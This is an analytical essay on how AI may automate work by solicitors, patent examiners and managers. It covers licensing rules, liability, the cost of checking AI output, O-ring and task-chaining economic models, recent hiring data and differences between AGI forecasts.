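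This is an impressive result for a service at that price, but people did more than the headlines suggest. One of Garfield's founders, a former City litigator, asked barristers' clerks he knew for names, and Taquidir chose Li from the list, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. Li has said that the case depended on whether a spoken agreement existed and what its terms were. Advocacy and witnesses matter a lot in that kind of dispute. He also called Garfield's documents "more than sufficient" for the trial, though he was on the winning side. The Law Gazette notes that the judgment is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much the documents contributed.

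By June Garfield had processed more than 600 claims and recovered around £500,000, according to the firm's own figures in Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). That is roughly £800 a claim, an amount few solicitors would find worth pursuing. Much of Garfield's work is therefore probably work that no attorney was doing.

### Licences and signatures

The legal blogger gexall (2026) notes that English law allows only people with the right licence to conduct litigation, and that anyone else who does so commits a crime. Law firms employ many people without that licence, and the Court of Appeal ruled in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) that they may run a case under supervision. According to Brick Court Chambers, a group of barristers, an unlicensed employee can take any step in a lawsuit on a licensed lawyer's behalf, without specific instructions for that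 case. The licensed lawyer remains responsible, and regulators decide how much supervision is enough.

The judgment concerns people, so it doesn't necessarily give software the same freedom. But if a regulator treated software like an unlicensed employee, one solicitor might answer for thousands of cases, and the licence would protect very few jobs. The law firm Beale expects disputes about employees who were in effect working on their own, and software that ran thousands of cases would invite the same complaint. Looser guidance on supervision might be enough to let firms replace most solicitors, though replacing all of them would require a change in the law.

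Some actions at the US patent office need a primary examiner's signature, which is a similar obstacle. The list of those actions comes from the office's own manual, so the office might be able to relax parts of the list without asking Congress. But an applicant whose application was rejected by software would probably ask a court whether the office's Director can delegate that decision to software.

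Middle managers have the least legal protection, since nobody needs a licence to run a department. A few laws limit what software may decide about employees. The European Union's data protection law, for example, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. A company there might need a person to confirm a dismissal, but one person could confirm dismissals for the whole company.

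### Mistakes and who pays for them

Unlike a solicitor, a model has no money and no career to lose, so somebody else, such as the law firm or the developer, has to take responsibility for its mistakes. They can insure against those mistakes. If one claim in 2,000 went wrong (an invented rate) and cost the client £7,000, covering the loss would add only £3.50 per claim to £400 in fees. But an insurer will hesitate if it doesn't know the failure rate, or if many claims could fail at once. A software fault could cause the same deadline to be missed in every open case, where a careless solicitor would miss just one. Better testing would help with both problems, but it is for lawmakers and courts to decide whether the developer or the law firm pays.

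Clients' wishes are less clear. Law360 cites a survey of more than 4,000 American and British consumers in which only 4% said they would trust legal AI on its own. Yet Garfield found hundreds of customers within about a year. People may be more willing to rely on AI when they would otherwise lose the money than when they answer a survey about trust in general. Garfield's customers also had solicitors behind the system, so they didn't have to trust AI on its own.

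### The cost of checking

Suppose an attorney needs four hours to write a motion. AI drafts one in minutes, but 30% of its drafts are so bad that she has to write the motion herself. If checking a draft takes an hour, she spends an average of 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 hours per motion with AI. If checking takes three hours because she has to read every cited case, she spends 4.2 hours and is better off without AI. A better system can produce fewer bad drafts, but she still spends three hours on every motion as long as she has to check the cases.

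Deciding when a person can safely stop checking a system's work is partly a statistical problem. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 cases without a failure. A firm that wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 checked cases in a row without an error. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. The patent office receives that many new applications in two working days, though checking them properly would take far longer. The oven company's manager won't dismiss even 300 people in his life, so he can't test a system this way on dismissals. A new version of the model may behave differently, and the count would then have to start again.

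Having a person check the work doesn't guarantee that errors get caught. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, lets their skills for those tasks fade, and leaves them to monitor machines, which people do badly for long periods. Recent legal cases fit this argument. Legal Cheek reports that in spring 2026 a London court criticised the firm Pinsent Masons over false submissions based on AI, and the American firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted to AI hallucinations in a filing. Both firms had plenty of qualified people who could have checked. A rule requiring a human signature can therefore preserve a job without making the work much safer.

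### When tasks multiply

A role can also survive because of how its tasks fit together. The economist Michael Kremer described the idea in 1993 and named it after the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger although thousands of other parts worked. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gives each task a quality q, which is the share of the product's full value that survives the way somebody does that task. Leaving out machinery, expected output is

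y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where n is the number of tasks and B is the output per worker if everyone does everything perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

Because the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, doing one task well is worth more when the others are also done well. Suppose the baker's $90,000 claim depends on ten tasks, and her attorney can raise the quality of one, arguing in court, from 0.8 to 0.9. If the other nine are also at 0.8, the improvement is worth about $1,200 (0.8^9 × 0.1 × $90,000). If AI has raised those nine to 0.99, the same improvement is worth about $8,200, so better AI has made a good courtroom attorney more valuable.

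Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time. The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains their model step by step. A worker with h hours divides them equally among n tasks, and the quality of each is a × h/n, where a is the worker's skill. If a machine takes over k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker has more time for the rest, and output becomes proportional to

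θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

In a 40-hour lawsuit with ten tasks, an attorney might spend four hours on each. If AI takes over five, she has eight hours for each of the others and does them twice as well. Output then rises even if the AI does its five tasks only a little more than half as well as she did. If AI takes over nine, she spends all 40 hours on the last task, and to outperform her the AI would have to do it more than ten times as well as she did in four hours. This exaggerates the effect, because ten times the preparation doesn't make an argument ten times better, but it shows why the last task can be the hardest to automate.

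Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when a job's tasks multiply each other's value, and that workers' incomes can rise while AI takes over part of the job. In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) similarly argue that automation replaces people in some tasks but increases the reward for skill in the remaining ones.

Higher pay per attorney doesn't necessarily mean more attorneys. In the earlier example, AI cuts an attorney's time on a lawsuit from 40 hours to 16. If fees fall by the same 60%, the effect on employment depends on how much demand rises. Employment falls by 37% if each 1% fall in price raises demand by about 0.5%, but grows by 58% if it raises demand by about 1.5%. We can't tell from the O-ring model which is closer to the truth. Many people with legal problems can't afford an attorney, which suggests that demand for low-priced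 legal work might grow a lot. There is less reason to expect such growth for patent examiners, since the number of inventions doesn't depend much on the cost of examining them.

The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas points out that a company gains much more from automating the last human task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because only then can it stop paying the wage. He therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants. But one reader concluded that if firms have little reason to finish automating a complicated job until only one task is left, workers such as consultants may become steadily more valuable and then lose their jobs almost overnight.

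### Redesigning the work

The O-ring argument assumes that the tasks in a job stay the same, with AI doing some and the person doing the rest. But a firm can change the job so that it no longer needs the person's tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this. In the model, a person has to check AI's work each time it is handed back, but when AI does several steps in a row (a "chain"), the person checks only the final result.

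Suppose a brief takes three steps: finding cases, outlining the argument and writing the text. The attorney needs an hour to check any AI output, and if the output fails, the AI tries again. She can write the outline herself in 45 minutes, which is quicker than checking an AI outline. The table shows how much of her time each arrangement takes on average.

| AI's success rate at each step | Attorney writes the outline | AI does all three steps |
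|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 70% | 3.6 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 90% | 3.0 hours | 1.4 hours |

At 70%, the attorney still makes better outlines than the AI, and making one takes her less time than a check. But she should give the step to the AI, because to do it herself she would have to stop and check the cases first. So a person can be better than AI at a task and still lose it if AI does the tasks before and after it. The change is also sudden, since earlier improvements left the outline with her and the improvement from 60% to 70% moves it to the AI.

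Demirer and colleagues found patterns of this kind in records of how people use AI. The steps that AI carries out tend to be next to each other in a workflow, and AI is more likely to do a given type of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. They had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order, which is a weakness, but they found the same clustering in business processes that practitioners had put in order. The data show that firms use AI for runs of adjacent steps, but not that anybody lost a job as a result.

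The model assumes that one check at the end works as well as several along the way. This is reasonable for code with good tests but much less so for a brief that never mentions the baker's phone call, because the attorney who would have noticed the gap while outlining now sees only a polished final text. *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason a firm may be slow to automate: doing one task makes people better at related ones. An attorney who reads the file herself argues better in court, so a firm may have her keep reading files even after AI can do it. The paper's model implies that automating the first few tasks in a group of related ones changes little, while automating the rest changes much more.

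Over time, firms can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. Demirer and colleagues describe a firm that hires one worker, possibly less skilled, to verify what used to be several people's work, though they don't predict whether jobs in general will become broader or narrower. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can save the top job and eliminate the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated part. A licensing rule could have this effect in law by keeping the partner who signs documents and removing the need for the junior who drafted them.

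### Jobs in law and management so far

The most recent survey of law as a whole shows little effect of AI on hiring. Relativity's *Most Legal Professionals Say AI Has Not Yet Changed Hiring* (2026) reports that 57.9% of respondents saw no effect, 24.2% reported more hiring and 9.2% less. Over 80% of legal professionals already used AI in their work. Relativity sells legal AI, so it has an interest in reassuring lawyers, though the research firm IDC did the analysis. The survey also counts respondents rather than jobs, so most would report growth if three small firms each added a paralegal while one very large firm halved its intake.

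The 100 largest US law firms hired 4,613 new graduates in 2025, down 22% from 5,917 a year earlier, according to Firm Prospects figures reported in Realtid's *Var tredje junior jurist rädd att förlora jobbet till AI*. Nearly half of the associates (lawyers who aren't partners) hired that year came from another firm. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work, and it resembles the fall in the number of young workers that Dominski and colleagues found in occupations exposed to AI.

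The timing does not fit that explanation well, however. Large American firms mostly recruit through summer programmes and choose the students well over a year before they start work, so they made many of the decisions behind the 2025 figure in 2023 and early 2024. AI could do much less legal work then, although partners may have been acting on what they expected it to do. Most of the graduates also found work. Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, reports that the US class of 2025 had the second highest employment rate ever, but that the class was smaller than usual. It also quotes a knowledge manager at a law firm who blames economic conditions for the fall in junior hiring in Britain, and suggests that clients doing more legal work in-house may also contribute.

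Not every large firm has cut back: Baker Botts hired 84 new associates in 2026, compared with 86 the year before. Large firms may want fewer beginners because of AI, but the 2025 decline can't show how many fewer. The 2027 and 2028 intakes will be better evidence, because firms will have chosen those students after seeing what AI agents can do.

There is less evidence on managers. Several technology companies have removed layers of management, but the trend began before AI could have done the work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was cutting layers in early 2023. Amazon's Andy Jassy told his divisions in September 2024 to raise the ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15%. When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources mentioned both AI and the wish for fewer layers. Days later Jassy told investors that the cuts weren't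 really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to the company's culture.

Executives can blame AI to make management cuts sound modern, or deny its role to avoid a row with staff. The cuts show that large companies think they can run with fewer managers, but the remaining managers may have taken on the work, or it may no longer get done. A better test would compare similar departments with and without AI tools on how many people each manager supervises, how often staff leave, and whether projects finish on time.

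### Forecasts that ask different questions

Because of these obstacles, it matters what a forecast of automation covers. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder", a system that could take over all the programming at a company developing advanced AI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead expect it around the end of the decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for AGI, with a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). For this panel, AGI means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

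The dates are about twenty years apart, but one concerns a single role and the other concerns hundreds. The second date depends on the slowest occupation. To see how much this could matter, suppose that every occupation has an even chance of falling to AI within four years of the end of 2026, and an even chance of falling in each further four years if it hasn't fallen yet. If N occupations fall independently, the chance that all of them have fallen after t years is

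(1 − 0.5^(t/4))^N

| Number of independent occupations | Year by which all have an even chance of having fallen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 |
| 10 | 2042 |
| 30 | 2048 |
| 100 | 2055 |

So someone who expects AI to master a typical occupation by 2030 could agree with the panel about AGI without contradiction. With thirty independent occupations, the wording of the question explains nearly all of the gap.

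Different assumptions give a much smaller effect. If the automation dates form a bell curve around 2030 with a standard deviation of two years, the last of a hundred independent occupations would be automated only about five years later, around 2035. Occupations also aren't independent, because the same models work in all of them, so a breakthrough in learning on the job would help automate the work of both attorneys and managers. If every occupation were automated at the same time, the number of occupations would make no difference. The wording might therefore explain nearly all of the gap or very little of it, depending on how much later the hardest occupations are automated than the rest.

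The panel's question also sets a higher bar than automation requires, because a system could automate the examiner's role by matching an ordinary examiner, without beating the best tenth. The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the year with an even chance is later.

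Some of the disagreement is surely about AI itself. The AI Futures forecasters rely on time horizons that double about every four months, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Both forecasts are about ability, though the automated coder is defined by the staff it could replace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton instead consider when AI will transform the economy, which they think will take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that they expect companies to adopt AI slowly and people to keep supervising it, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. The article also raises the possibility that less cautious firms will adopt AI faster and outcompete the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if the automated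 coder arrives when forecast.

Asking the same people both questions would be the simplest way to tell how much of the twenty-year gap between the forecasts comes from wording and how much from disagreement. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expected an automated coder around 2030, the different definitions would explain most of the gap, but they would explain very little of it if the panel said 2045.
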